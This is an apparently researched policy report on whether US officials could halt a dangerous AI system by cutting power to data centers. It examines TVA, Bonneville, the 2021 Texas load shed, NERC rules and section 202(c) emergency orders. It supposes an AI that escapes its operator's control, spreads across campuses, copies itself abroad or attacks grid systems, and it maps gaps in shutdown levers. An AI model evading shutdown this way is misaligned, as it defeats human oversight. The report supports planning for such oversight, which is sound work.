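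Steps 40 and 60 are closer to what a halt would require. Step 40 applies to large customers, and step 60 shows that TVA has some means of disconnecting load from its own system when local companies cannot or will not act quickly enough. At Colossus 1, that might mean isolating the substation that serves the site. But the program exists to keep the grid stable, and the local companies agreed to it on that understanding. Their quick response in a snowstorm is therefore weaker evidence of how they would respond to an order about one customer's software when the grid is not under strain.

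TVA also found that slow internal approvals had delayed its messages to customers and the public. An order to halt an AI system would need more approvals and far more explanation than a load cut that control-room staff had planned for.

### Who controls Bonneville

Bonneville has a shorter chain of command. It is run by an administrator and has no board that could lose its quorum. Since 1977, the law has placed Bonneville's functions under the Secretary of Energy, who acts through the administrator. The Secretary can therefore instruct the administrator, and the President can instruct the Secretary. Bonneville remains a distinct entity within the Department of Energy and pays its costs from what it charges customers.

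The Bonneville Power Administration sells the output of 31 federal dams, one nuclear plant that it does not own, and several small plants. Most of this power goes to more than 100 public utility districts (local government electricity suppliers run by elected commissioners, common in Washington state), cooperatives and city utilities. Bonneville also owns about three-quarters of the high-voltage transmission in its region.

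In its March 2026 proposal to join a new regional power market, the Bonneville Power Administration (2026) says it sells power, operates transmission lines, sells the right to use them, and balances supply and demand across its area. Elsewhere, different companies or agencies often hold these roles. On paper, one federal official can therefore control both the electricity and the transmission lines.

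The Secretary still could not order the administrator to ignore the law. The Northwest Power Act of 1980 requires Bonneville to offer each eligible public utility enough power to cover the demand that the utility's own resources cannot meet. Bonneville has signed long-term contracts to do so, and it has no general authority to withhold electricity because it disapproves of how a utility's customer will use it.

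### Why Bonneville does not supply most data centers

The same act discourages large new industries from using federal power. In 1980 Congress feared that cheap electricity from the dams would draw factories to the Northwest from the rest of the country. It therefore told Bonneville to charge more for power for a "new large single load", a facility whose demand grows by at least 10 average megawatts within 12 months. An average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year, so the threshold is 87,600 megawatt-hours of added annual use. A large AI campus can use that much electricity in a few weeks.

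According to the Bonneville Power Administration's *New large single load* (2020), the local utility must tell Bonneville when it expects a customer's demand to grow past the rule's threshold. Bonneville decides what counts as a single facility, using factors such as whether its parts depend on each other and whether the utility bills them together. It then monitors the facility's demand. Once a facility passes the threshold, it remains a new large single load permanently, even if its demand later falls. The utility must serve it either with federal power at the higher rate, which reflects the cost of new supply, or with power from another source.

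A utility that hopes to keep a facility's growth under the threshold can pay the ordinary rate in the meantime. If the facility grows past the threshold, Bonneville bills the utility for the difference between the ordinary and higher rates, back to the start of that 12-month period. Bonneville's *2026 Power Rate Schedules and General Rate Schedule Provisions* still includes the higher rate. Many utilities avoid it by buying power for their data centers elsewhere, which changes what Bonneville can cut.

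Amazon operates many data centers in the territory of Umatilla Electric Cooperative, in northeastern Oregon, and they now account for most of the cooperative's demand. The cooperative buys federal power from Bonneville for its farms, homes and older businesses, but it has obtained most of the electricity for Amazon's new data centers from other suppliers. If Bonneville stopped selling power to the cooperative, irrigators and households would lose their cheapest supply, but the other suppliers' contracts for the data centers would continue.

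Bonneville has more control over delivery. Its transmission lines carry much of the power that the cooperative uses, whoever generated it. As with Dominion's lines to Rappahannock's substations, Bonneville could cut off a campus without cutting off other customers only where a substation served the campus alone. Otherwise it would need the cooperative, which operates the local switches that separate one customer from another. Bonneville's transmission terms would also have to permit the interruption. They allow interruptions to keep the grid reliable but do not mention dangerous customers.

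Other utilities in the region depend on Bonneville even less. Grant County Public Utility District, in central Washington, supplies Microsoft and other data center companies in the town of Quincy. It owns two large dams on the Columbia River and balances its own supply and demand. Bonneville could disconnect its lines from the district's network, but the dams could still send power to Quincy. A request to cut that power would go to the district's five elected commissioners.

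The rule on large loads would make a halt easier in one way. Bonneville must identify and monitor each facility that might pass the threshold, so it should know where most of the large data centers on its customers' systems are. PJM is only beginning to collect that information in its own region.

### The aluminum smelters of 2000 and 2001

Bonneville has removed a very large industrial load from its system before. In 2000 the Northwest had ten aluminum smelters, which together could use 2,500 to 3,000 megawatts. Most bought electricity directly from Bonneville rather than through a local utility.

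That year a power crisis began in California's new electricity market and spread across the West. A drought soon made it worse by reducing the dams' output. Wholesale prices rose to several hundred dollars per megawatt-hour, while the smelters were paying Bonneville $20 to $25. Several companies found they could earn more by closing their smelters and reselling the electricity than by making aluminum. Kaiser Aluminum, which owned two smelters in Washington, made hundreds of millions of dollars this way.

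Bonneville faced a further shortage in October 2001, when new contracts would commit it to supply roughly 3,000 megawatts more than it had. It warned that buying the missing power on the market could raise its rates by 250 percent or more. In April 2001 the acting administrator, Steve Wright, asked the smelters to stay closed for up to two years and asked the region's utilities to cut their purchases by up to 10 percent. Bonneville offered to pay for reductions, including money to support idled workers. By late June it had enough agreements to limit the rate increase to 46 percent. Nearly all the smelters had shut down by then, and some never reopened.

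So a federal supplier removed about as much demand as several of today's largest AI campuses use. But the final agreements came almost three months after Wright's request, and some smelters had closed well before he asked. The companies also gained from stopping, because electricity had become worth more than the aluminum it could make.

An AI company would rarely be in that position. Anthropic pays about $5,000 for each megawatt-hour that Colossus 1's computing equipment can use, many times the price of electricity during most of the crisis. Fully compensating SpaceX for a shutdown would be enormously expensive, though perhaps affordable for a few days if the alternative were a catastrophe.

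Bonneville's older contracts with the smelters are a better model. In return for cheaper power, the companies let Bonneville interrupt about a quarter of their load at almost any time, without further negotiation. Under the 1980 act, sales to these industries were meant to provide a reserve for everyone else. Some equipment could be cut off only briefly, because molten aluminum begins to solidify in a smelter's pots after a few hours without electricity. A data center might lose unfinished work in a power cut, but its chips would normally survive and could stay off for as long as necessary.

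### Lawsuits and the reach of federal ownership

Customers can sue both federal suppliers. The TVA Act allows lawsuits against TVA, and in *Thacker v. TVA* (2019) the Supreme Court held that TVA can generally be sued over its commercial activities just as a private company can. Selling electricity is a commercial activity, so if SpaceX has a direct contract with TVA, it could sue for breach after a power cut. The Court left TVA some protection from lawsuits that might gravely interfere with its governmental work. TVA would probably argue that shutting down a dangerous AI system on the President's behalf was governmental work.

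An old clause in the TVA Act also lets the government take over TVA's property for war purposes during a war or a national emergency declared by Congress. An emergency declared by the President alone would not be enough. The government must pay damages to customers whose power contracts it violates. The clause at least suggests that Congress was once willing to let the government take the power first and compensate customers later.

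Challenges to Bonneville's final decisions under the Northwest Power Act go straight to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. A full case there takes many months, but the court can suspend a decision sooner, so it could halt a power interruption already under way. A utility such as Umatilla would have the strongest claim, since its contract is with Bonneville, while Amazon's is with Umatilla.

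Federally owned suppliers serve only a small part of the country's advanced AI capacity. In Memphis, TVA could withdraw 300 megawatts from Colossus 1 and, if Musk's figure is right, almost a gigawatt from Colossus 2. No agreed figure exists for how much power frontier AI systems use in the United States. If they used between 10 and 20 gigawatts in late 2026, which seems plausible given the size of the largest campuses, those two connections would be roughly 6 to 13 percent of the total. The effect of a cut would be smaller than that share suggests because of the on-site generators.

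Most of the total capacity is at campuses outside the territory of TVA and Bonneville. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana had 1,632 megawatts of computing power in operation by October 2026, and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana had 910, according to figures that *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes to Epoch AI. Bonneville's region has many cloud data centers but few of the largest AI training sites, so its share is probably no more than a few percent, and local utilities control most of the switches. Even with complete obedience from both suppliers, a President would need another way to cut power to at least four-fifths of the capacity.

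## The February 2021 winter storm: cutting load across many utilities at once

Most AI campuses buy power from utilities that the federal government does not own, so halting many sites at once would require private companies, cities and cooperatives to act together. They did so in February 2021, when grid operators in Texas and neighboring states ordered utilities to disconnect customers during a severe freeze. The Texas utilities cut more than 10 gigawatts of demand in less than an hour. If frontier AI systems in the United States use between 10 and 20 gigawatts, the Texas cut was about the low end of that range.

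More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, some for four days, and at least 210 people died, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the grid's reliability standards.) But the storm is also the best evidence that divided ownership doesn't have to slow a power cut.

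### Fifty-five minutes in Texas

American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz, or cycles per second. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and if it falls too far, power plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

Just after midnight on February 15, Texas power plants were failing faster than ERCOT could replace them. ERCOT first called on customers it pays to reduce their use, but this was not enough. It then ordered five compulsory cuts in 40 minutes:

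| Time | New cut ordered (MW) | Total ordered (MW) | Frequency (hertz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 | 10,500 | Recovering |

At 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Many plants disconnect after nine minutes below that level. FERC and NERC found that if the frequency had stayed there that long, Texas would have lost about 17,000 megawatts of generation and perhaps its whole grid.

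By 2:15, demand was down by 10,745 megawatts. Automatic relays, which disconnect circuits when frequency drops, contributed about 276 megawatts of that. The last two orders, totaling 5,500 megawatts, had taken effect within 20 minutes.

ERCOT divides each cut among the utilities in proportion to their peak demand in the previous year. S&P Global's *ERCOT lost almost half of generation capacity in storm* (2021) lists 17 utilities and their shares. Grouping them by owner, and applying the shares to the 20,000 megawatts that ERCOT had ordered by that evening, gives these approximate amounts:

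| Owner | Share of the cut | Part of 20,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Four investor-owned companies | 72.2% | 14,400 |
| Eight city-owned utilities | 13.0% | 2,600 |
| Four cooperatives | 8.8% | 1,800 |
| Lower Colorado River Authority, a state agency | 6.0% | 1,200 |

Oncor, the investor-owned company that serves Dallas, had the largest share, about 7,200 megawatts. Lamar County Electric Cooperative's share was 14 megawatts. A small cooperative could have been half an hour late without visibly changing the statewide total, so the total is poor evidence that every utility acted on time. In a halt, a delay like that could matter a great deal if the late utility served the one campus where an AI system was still running.

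### The cuts in neighboring regions

SPP and MISO were also short of power, though they could import some from farther east. At 12:04 p.m. on February 15, SPP ordered a cut of 610 megawatts that lasted about an hour. The next morning it ordered a cut of 1,359 megawatts at 6:44 and another of the same size about half an hour later. It had restored power to everyone by 10:07.

At 6:40 p.m. on February 16, MISO ordered a 700-megawatt power cut across its southern region because too much power was flowing south over the lines from its northern region. The flow was back under its limit within 20 minutes. MISO restored power to the last customers about two hours after the order.

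MISO also ordered separate cuts to protect overloaded lines, and these cuts are closer to what a halt would require. At 4:55 a.m. on February 15 it ordered 500 megawatts off in one part of eastern Texas, and at 5:33 it added 300 megawatts there. By the following morning it had ordered 1,400 megawatts off in eastern Texas and western Louisiana. MISO had to specify the area because a cut elsewhere would not have relieved the lines, but it let the local utilities choose which customers to cut off.

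Nobody commanded all three operators. They shared information, and MISO delayed restricting SPP's imports for several hours because it knew how bad conditions were in SPP and Texas. But each operator ordered cuts on its own schedule, in response to its own shortage. An official who wanted to shut down data center campuses in Texas, Louisiana and Virginia at once would have to persuade several operators to act together, and the 2021 storm did not test that kind of coordination.

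### The federal order that weekend

On Sunday, February 14, ERCOT asked the Department of Energy for an emergency order under section 202(c). The Department granted it the same day, and the order ran through February 19, according to ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2021).

That is quick enough for many AI emergencies, but this request was easy to grant. ERCOT had asked for the order, which, according to the Department of Energy, let specified power plants run at maximum output. A data center would oppose an order to disconnect it, and its utility might too. The cuts that began the next morning did not depend on the Sunday order, because ERCOT already had the authority to order them.

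### Why the utilities complied

The authority to order cuts across so many owners rests partly on section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, two years after a blackout across the Northeast. The section, as quoted in the National Law Review, gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" for approving and enforcing reliability standards. That system includes the high-voltage grid and the power plants that keep it stable, but not local distribution wires.

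Section 215 applies despite the exemption in section 201(f), and it applies in Texas too. Texas RE (2026), the body that monitors compliance there, cites a federal rule that requires users, owners and operators everywhere in the United States except Alaska and Hawaii to register. A city-owned utility therefore has much weaker grounds for disputing a reliability standard than for disputing a section 202(c) order.

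NERC drafts the standards, the industry votes on them, and FERC decides whether to approve them. Violations can cost most utilities more than $1 million a day.

Under these standards, each region has a reliability coordinator, the body with the highest authority over the grid in real time. ERCOT, SPP, MISO and PJM are the coordinators for their regions. A coordinator can issue an operating instruction, a command to change the state of equipment on the grid. The recipient must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. With these rules in place, a utility can skip most of the legal discussion it would otherwise need during an emergency.

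The instruction usually passes through three levels:

1. The coordinator decides that its region must shed load and tells each transmission operator how much.
2. The transmission operator, which runs part of the high-voltage grid, divides its amount among the local utilities.
3. The local utilities choose circuits and open the switches.

A large company such as Oncor does the second and third jobs itself. In Texas, state rules also bind each level, and every local utility must either register as a transmission operator or appoint one to act for it, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Load Shed Protocols for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* (2022). In 2022 Lamar County Electric Cooperative was a transmission operator but was not on ERCOT's emergency hotline, so the city of Garland took ERCOT's emergency calls for it.

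In *Existing Involuntary Load Shed Processes*, Woodfin (2021) told the Texas commission after the storm that transmission operators must have round-the-clock staff who control the breakers. Most operators can open breakers remotely. Of the 19 transmission operators that ERCOT surveyed in 2021, eight had software that selected and disconnected circuits at the click of a button. Six had staff who chose the circuits one by one, four used a mixture of remote and manual switching, and one sent workers into the field. On a winter day with 65,000 megawatts of demand, the operators together could shed about 4,900 megawatts in five minutes, 12,400 in 15 and 21,700 in 30.

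They also practice shedding load. At the time of the storm, MISO ran monthly load-shedding drills with each of the local bodies that carry out its orders. SPP sent a test instruction every quarter and held an annual drill that all its transmission operators joined voluntarily. ERCOT had canceled its winter 2020 drills because of the pandemic, but its utilities still complied, perhaps because they had practiced in earlier years. Since the storm, Texas law has required load-shedding exercises, and ERCOT planned to hold at least two a year.

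In the Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*, the legislature also told the commission to adopt a rule dividing future cuts among cooperatives, city utilities and private companies according to their seasonal peak demand. Every utility therefore still takes a predictable share of the cuts. In a coordinated shutdown of AI data centers, a few utilities would lose their most valuable customers while the rest would lose nothing. Those few would have more reason to question the order than any Texas utility had in 2021.

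### An amount of power, with no customer named

The Public Utility Commission of Texas reported that ERCOT has no "visibility into or authority over" which customers lose power. TVA's 2022 orders to its local power companies also named no customers.

The way utilities chose which customers to cut in 2021 would have been very poorly suited to stopping an AI campus. Utilities try to avoid cutting circuits that serve hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. They also tend to spare large industrial customers connected directly to the transmission grid, because a sudden loss of power can make a refinery or chemical plant dangerous. Many of the largest AI campuses also connect at transmission voltages, so an order like ERCOT's could have blacked out the surrounding suburbs and left the campus running. Senate Bill 6 has since changed this for newly connected data centers in Texas.

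The people ordering and making the cuts also knew little about some of the customers. Utilities disconnected gas wells and processing plants that supplied fuel to power stations, which worsened the shortage they were trying to relieve. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. ERCOT had not anticipated the problem, because it did not carry out the cuts itself.

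If utilities did not know which circuits kept their own power plants supplied with gas, they are unlikely to know which ones feed a particular AI model. An official would need to tell them which sites to cut off, and preferably which substations. Preparing that list would probably take much longer than opening the breakers, and the model might be running elsewhere by the time the list was ready.

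Cutting load quickly was also safer in 2021 than it would be in a halt, because the grid had too little generation and every megawatt disconnected helped. Even then, the frequency rose slightly above its normal range at 2:09 a.m. as the last cuts took effect. On a grid with enough power, the campuses would probably have to disconnect in stages to keep the frequency from rising too far.

### Registering data centers with NERC

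NERC's standards have so far applied to utilities, power plants and grid operators, not to the data centers they serve. That is beginning to change because data centers can disturb the grid. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about them. It had evaluated about 33,300 megawatts of operating data centers and found that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of that load would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Even this alert required answers only from companies already registered with NERC, not from the data centers themselves, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

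On July 16, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to propose standards for "computational loads" and rules for registering the companies responsible for them by the end of the year. These loads include AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The order could lead to such customers being held directly accountable under section 215 for the first time, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

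NERC's proposals narrowed as they developed. The April draft covered sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts, if they had more than one megawatt of computing equipment (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). The version that passed the industry's final ballot in October raised the minimums to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). FERC must approve them before they can become binding.

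In August, NERC (2026) proposed two new kinds of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. Coordinators would then know which company is responsible for each large computing site. If the final standards also require these companies to obey operating instructions, a coordinator could for the first time order them directly to reduce a data center's demand, instead of relying only on its utility.

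That would fill one gap in Dominion's terms of service, which bind the utility but give it no control over the customer's chips. But the data center could probably comply by switching to its own generators, since that would relieve the grid just as much. The registered company might also be the wrong one to call about an AI system. At Colossus 1, the registered company would presumably be SpaceX, while Anthropic uses the chips.

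### Whether a coordinator could pass on an order to stop an AI system

A coordinator probably could not issue such an order on its own authority. Section 215 defines reliable operation as keeping the grid within its physical limits, so that a sudden disturbance does not cause instability or cascading failures. An AI system copying itself abroad or designing a pathogen would not threaten those limits while the grid had enough power. The utility could also refuse to cut off its data center on the ground that doing so would break a legal requirement, such as Virginia's duty to serve.

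The case would be different if the AI system endangered the grid. The definition of reliable operation includes disturbances from a "cybersecurity incident", which the act limits to attacks on the computers and networks that the grid needs to run reliably. If an AI system in a Virginia data center were attacking PJM's control systems, or making the campus's demand swing violently, PJM would have a good argument for ordering the campus off. But PJM would need some evidence that the cut would help, because an attack that had already spread to other computers might continue without the campus.

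A coordinator who wanted to help could describe an AI shutdown as a reliability measure. Control-room staff might well comply, because they are trained to follow instructions first and dispute them later. In the first hour, this might be the fastest way to cut the power. But the grid's records would show that the stated reason was false, and the utility could face a lawsuit for a cut it made in good faith. Utilities might then question the coordinator's instructions in the next winter storm.

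The coordinator could more safely relay someone else's order. If an official had valid legal power to disconnect a named campus, the coordinator could use its hotline to send the order to the right control room in minutes, and the staff there would know how to confirm it. The order's legal force would come from the official's power, so the coordinator would not have to claim that the grid was in danger.

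Section 202(c) lets the Secretary of Energy send orders through grid operators, but in September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington limited the section to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response", as the Congressional Research Service quotes the ruling. The Secretary would therefore face the same obstacle as the coordinator in cutting power to an AI system that was not harming the grid.

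## The 2026 federal emergency orders on data centers and their legal limits

In 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright repeatedly authorized grid operators to move data centers off the grid, sometimes across 13 states at once. These orders came closer than any earlier federal action to halting data centers at multiple sites. He issued them under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which he had also used to keep the Craig and Stanton coal plants open.

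A data center that obeyed one of these orders would have switched to its own generators, so its computers would have kept running. The September ruling on the Michigan coal plant also gave section 202(c) a much narrower meaning than Wright's department had. A Secretary could use the section against a dangerous AI system only if it covered a different kind of danger and permitted a different kind of order.

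### What section 202(c) allows

The section applies during any war in which the United States is engaged. It also applies in an emergency, which the Secretary may find to exist because of:

- a sudden increase in demand for electricity;
- a shortage of electricity, or of facilities to generate or transmit it;
- a shortage of fuel or water for power plants; or
- "other causes".

In either situation, the Secretary may order "temporary connections of facilities" and "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as broad discretion to require "almost any change" to how the electricity system operates, as long as it is temporary.

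Grid operators and utilities usually ask for these orders, but the Secretary can issue them without a request, notice or a hearing. The section does not list who must obey. Orders before 2026 mostly went to grid operators, utilities and the owners of power plants. The Stanton challengers raised the question of whether the section binds city-owned utilities and some cooperatives.

No single time limit applies to every order. According to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, an order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the Department of Energy can renew it any number of times. A company keeps its protection from environmental penalties even if a court later sets the order aside. Since 2000, the shortest order, for Texas in September 2023, covered four hours on each of two days. The longest series of orders kept two coal-fired units in Virginia available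 from June 2017 to March 2019.

The government once used this power rarely. One compilation that the Congressional Research Service cites found 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War. The Service's own list has 39 events from 2000 to October 1, 2026, more than half of which began in 2025 or 2026. The National Law Review counts orders, and one event can lead to many. It found 21 orders from 1977 to 2024 and 61 in the last two years. The Department numbered an October 2026 order for PJM as the 50th of that year, which supports the higher recent figure.

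### From a January letter to the October order

On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Wright wrote to grid operators nationwide. He offered to issue emergency orders to use customers' backup generators if the power plants on the grid were insufficient. The offer excluded generators at critical facilities.

The orders were meant to save grid power for customers with no other supply. The Department of Energy estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. If data centers ran on their own generators during a shortage, a grid operator might avoid blacking out homes.

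Seven organizations asked for such orders that winter and received them: ERCOT, PJM, two Duke Energy utilities in the Carolinas, and three public power suppliers in Florida. Wright signed PJM's order at 6:58 p.m. on January 26. The requests resumed with the first hot weather in May. The main orders with known dates or months were these:

| Grid operator | In effect | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | January 26–31 | Winter Storm Fern |
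| PJM | May 18–20 | Early heat, with many plants and lines out for maintenance |
| PJM | June 30–July 3, then extended | Heat wave |
| PJM | From mid-July | Heat wave |
| SPP | July | Heat wave |
| PJM | October 13–16 | Unusual warmth during autumn maintenance |

PJM waited one to three days for each summer order whose dates the Department of Energy has published. It asked on May 17, June 27 and July 13, and received orders on May 18, June 30 and July 14. PJM was asking for a measure Wright had already offered, so an order that a utility or data center opposed might well take longer to prepare.

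The Department also issued orders for heat waves in the Carolinas in June, in July and twice in September, and for PJM in September. The Congressional Research Service lists these orders but doesn't specify which covered backup generators.

On Friday, October 9, FERC rejected PJM's plan to curtail new data centers before other customers. The following Monday, Wright signed the October order, which let PJM switch data centers to their own generators for four days. FERC had rejected a permanent rule made under ordinary powers, while Wright used an emergency power for an order that expired that Friday. PJM expected demand above 111,500 megawatts while 61,591 megawatts of generation was out of service, and it thought it might come within 900 megawatts of its minimum reserve on October 14, according to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026). Dominion's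 territory was among the three areas most at risk.

Published counts of the backup-generator orders differ mainly because they stop at different dates. In late July, Hoplamazian counted six orders for PJM and SPP since May, including extensions (*Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). As of October 1, the Congressional Research Service counted seven during the summer, in addition to the winter orders for seven recipients. The two counts are consistent if the Department issued one more order after July, or two if the May order doesn't count as summer. With the October order, the total for the year was at least 15.

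### What grid operators could require of data centers

The January and May orders for PJM had almost the same terms. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), in effect from May 18 to 20, allowed PJM to direct backup generation to run at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. It specifically included "hyperscaler facilities", the very large data centers of the biggest cloud companies. The order applied to standby generators, batteries and any other backup supply, whether or not the equipment was synchronized with the grid.

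PJM could turn to the backup generators only as a last resort. Grid operators use three levels of Energy Emergency Alert, and at level 3 they are cutting off ordinary customers or are about to. Before asking for level 3, an operator must have every available power plant running and must have called on customers who agreed in advance to reduce their use. PJM could use the backup generators after taking those steps, either just before declaring level 3 or during it.

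The order exempted generators that served a critical need. Its examples were:

- defense and homeland security sites;
- hospitals, 911 call centers and first responders;
- air traffic control;
- water and wastewater treatment plants; and
- natural gas pipelines and gathering systems.

A data center running a military AI system might therefore have claimed an exemption. If that system were the dangerous one, a halt could not allow the exemption.

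The May order set no minimum size for a site and no notice period. PJM had a day to send the Department of Energy a list of the generators it had called on. Owners had to follow environmental rules as far as the emergency allowed. The Department's earlier *Order No. 202-26-06* included a sentence expressly preserving their duty to pay emissions fees and buy allowances, but the May order dropped it.

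Wright addressed both orders to PJM and to the "backup generation resources," presumably meaning the companies that own them. He was claiming federal authority over equipment on the customer's side of the connection, whereas Dominion's terms of service and TVA's emergency program both work through the electricity supplier. The January order had PJM work with the companies that own transmission lines. The May order added local distribution companies, which are more likely to have a data center's contact details.

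Neither order set a penalty for a data center that refused, and neither required the utility to disconnect it. During a level 3 alert, PJM could still order load shedding, and the utility could cut power to that data center as part of its share.

In its May request, PJM said it intended data centers to "rely on power generated by those facilities rather than grid power". An AI model running inside one would continue without interruption, powered by the generators that a halt would need to keep off.

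The preparations could still help with a halt. PJM and its utilities now have a reason to know which large customers have generators and whom to call. For some of the winter orders, the Department published lists of the generators that grid operators had identified. Those lists would help an official work out where to send a second order forbidding backup power.

### Whether anyone used the power

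Hoplamazian reported that PJM and SPP had not used it by late July. PJM came close in early July, when demand on its system set a record. It warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, but then did not need them to switch.

The Department issued three emergency orders for Florida during exceptionally cold weather in February, and the American Public Power Association reported that backup generation was used there, possibly under the orders. None of the largest AI campuses is in Florida, so this is probably weak evidence of how one would respond to such an order. As of October 1, the Congressional Research Service considered it unclear how much grid operators had used backup generators under the orders.

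An accident in July gave a better idea of the physical effect. A group of data centers in Northern Virginia abruptly left the grid together and switched to backup power without an order. About 3 percent of PJM's demand disappeared, and the grid's frequency changed. According to Hoplamazian, Reuters reported voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

Data centers also had little reason to fight these orders. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, called them "probably a win-win", because a data center might pay for some fuel but would avoid an outage and the blame for one. An order to stop computing would offer owners no such benefit, so the cooperation PJM could expect in a heat wave is poor evidence that they would comply with one.

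### The Campbell plant and the meaning of "emergency"

The main court case on section 202(c) was about a coal plant. Consumers Energy, an investor-owned utility in Michigan, planned to close its 1,560-megawatt J.H. Campbell plant at the end of May 2025. The state commission had approved the closure after a year-long review, and MISO, the regional grid operator, had found that the replacement supply would be enough.

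On May 23, a week before the plant was due to close, Wright ordered MISO and Consumers to keep it available for 90 days. The Department then extended the order four times, for a total of 450 days, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). Running the plant past its closing date had cost $259 million by the time of the ruling, and Consumers was trying to recover the money from customers in 11 states, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*.

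The Department based its first order on a reliability assessment by NERC and on MISO's auction for generating capacity. But the assessment had found "adequate anticipated resources" for normal peak demand, and the auction had secured enough capacity for the summer. When challengers asked the Department to reconsider, it added that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups took the case to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing in May 2026, a lawyer for the groups compared the choice to that of a driver approaching a red light, who would "look first to the regular brake, not the emergency brake", Inside Climate News reported.

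The court ruled for the challengers on September 11, 2026. In the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for a three-judge panel. She began with the place of the emergency power among its neighbors in the statute:

1. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily across a region.
2. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a company to connect to others and sell them power, but only if a state or a utility asks.
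3. Section 202(c) lets the Department order similar action in an emergency, without anyone's request.

She took this sequence to mean that Congress intended the third power as a last resort. Limiting what FERC can do under section 202(b) would make little sense if the Department could do the same thing at any time by declaring an emergency. History also supported her reading, because states have decided for almost a century which power plants to build and close.

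The court concluded that an emergency must threaten the grid's reliability and require an immediate response from the Department itself. It called the emergency authority "a narrow, last-resort backstop". Before using it, the Department must find that the responsible state has not dealt with the risk and will not do so in time.

The harm does not have to be immediate. The court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that would cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now, and said the Department could act if the state could not or would not. But the court set the Campbell order aside because it described only a possible shortfall, with no details of when, where or how likely it was, and because Michigan, MISO and FERC all had ways of dealing with one.

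The ruling came almost 16 months after Wright signed the order, which had long since expired. Consumers had kept the plant open the whole time, and the ruling did not close it because the challenges to the four extensions were still pending.

The backup-generator orders are much easier to defend legally. They lasted days, grid operators asked for them, and they responded to the kind of extreme weather that the court accepted as a traditional use of section 202(c). The October order, issued a month after the ruling, specified the dates, the region and the expected margin in megawatts. The Department might also have to show that the states could not solve the problem themselves, but 13 state governments could hardly have organized an alternative in a weekend.

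The ruling may not be final. By October 27 the Department had asked all the court's judges to rehear the case (Cedar News, *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case*, 2026). A coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had limited the Department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*, 2026). Michigan and the environmental groups replied that the Department had misread the ruling (Mehta, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 18. If the court refuses it, the Department can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

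### Using section 202(c) to stop an AI system

Suppose an AI system has escaped its operator's control and is running at three campuses in different states, all on well-supplied grids. The Secretary orders the local utilities to disconnect the campuses.

A lawyer defending that order would begin with the words "other causes", a catch-all that Congress added after listing shortages of power, equipment, fuel and water. Congress also left the choice of remedy to the Secretary's judgment and allowed action without a hearing. The lawyer could add that the D.C. Circuit was considering the planned closure of an old coal plant and had no reason to think about a sudden catastrophe. An AI system spread over three states would also be a good example of a danger that no single state could handle.

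The other side has the better argument. A catch-all at the end of a list usually covers only things of the same kind as the other items, and every other item on this list is a reason electricity might run short. The same reading limits the phrase "for any other reason" in Virginia's emergency law. The D.C. Circuit wrote that section 202(c) is for a risk of substantial harm "from inadequate electricity supply". The Department's regulations define an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". The Department could try to change its regulations, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

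The Secretary would also have trouble ordering a customer's disconnection because section 202(c) does not list it among the permitted commands. The section covers connecting facilities and generating, delivering, exchanging and transmitting electricity. These are all ways to supply power, and the court summarized them as "connection of facilities and provision of electricity". The Congressional Research Service notes that none of the orders on the Department's website even tested whether the Secretary can tell a power plant to produce less.

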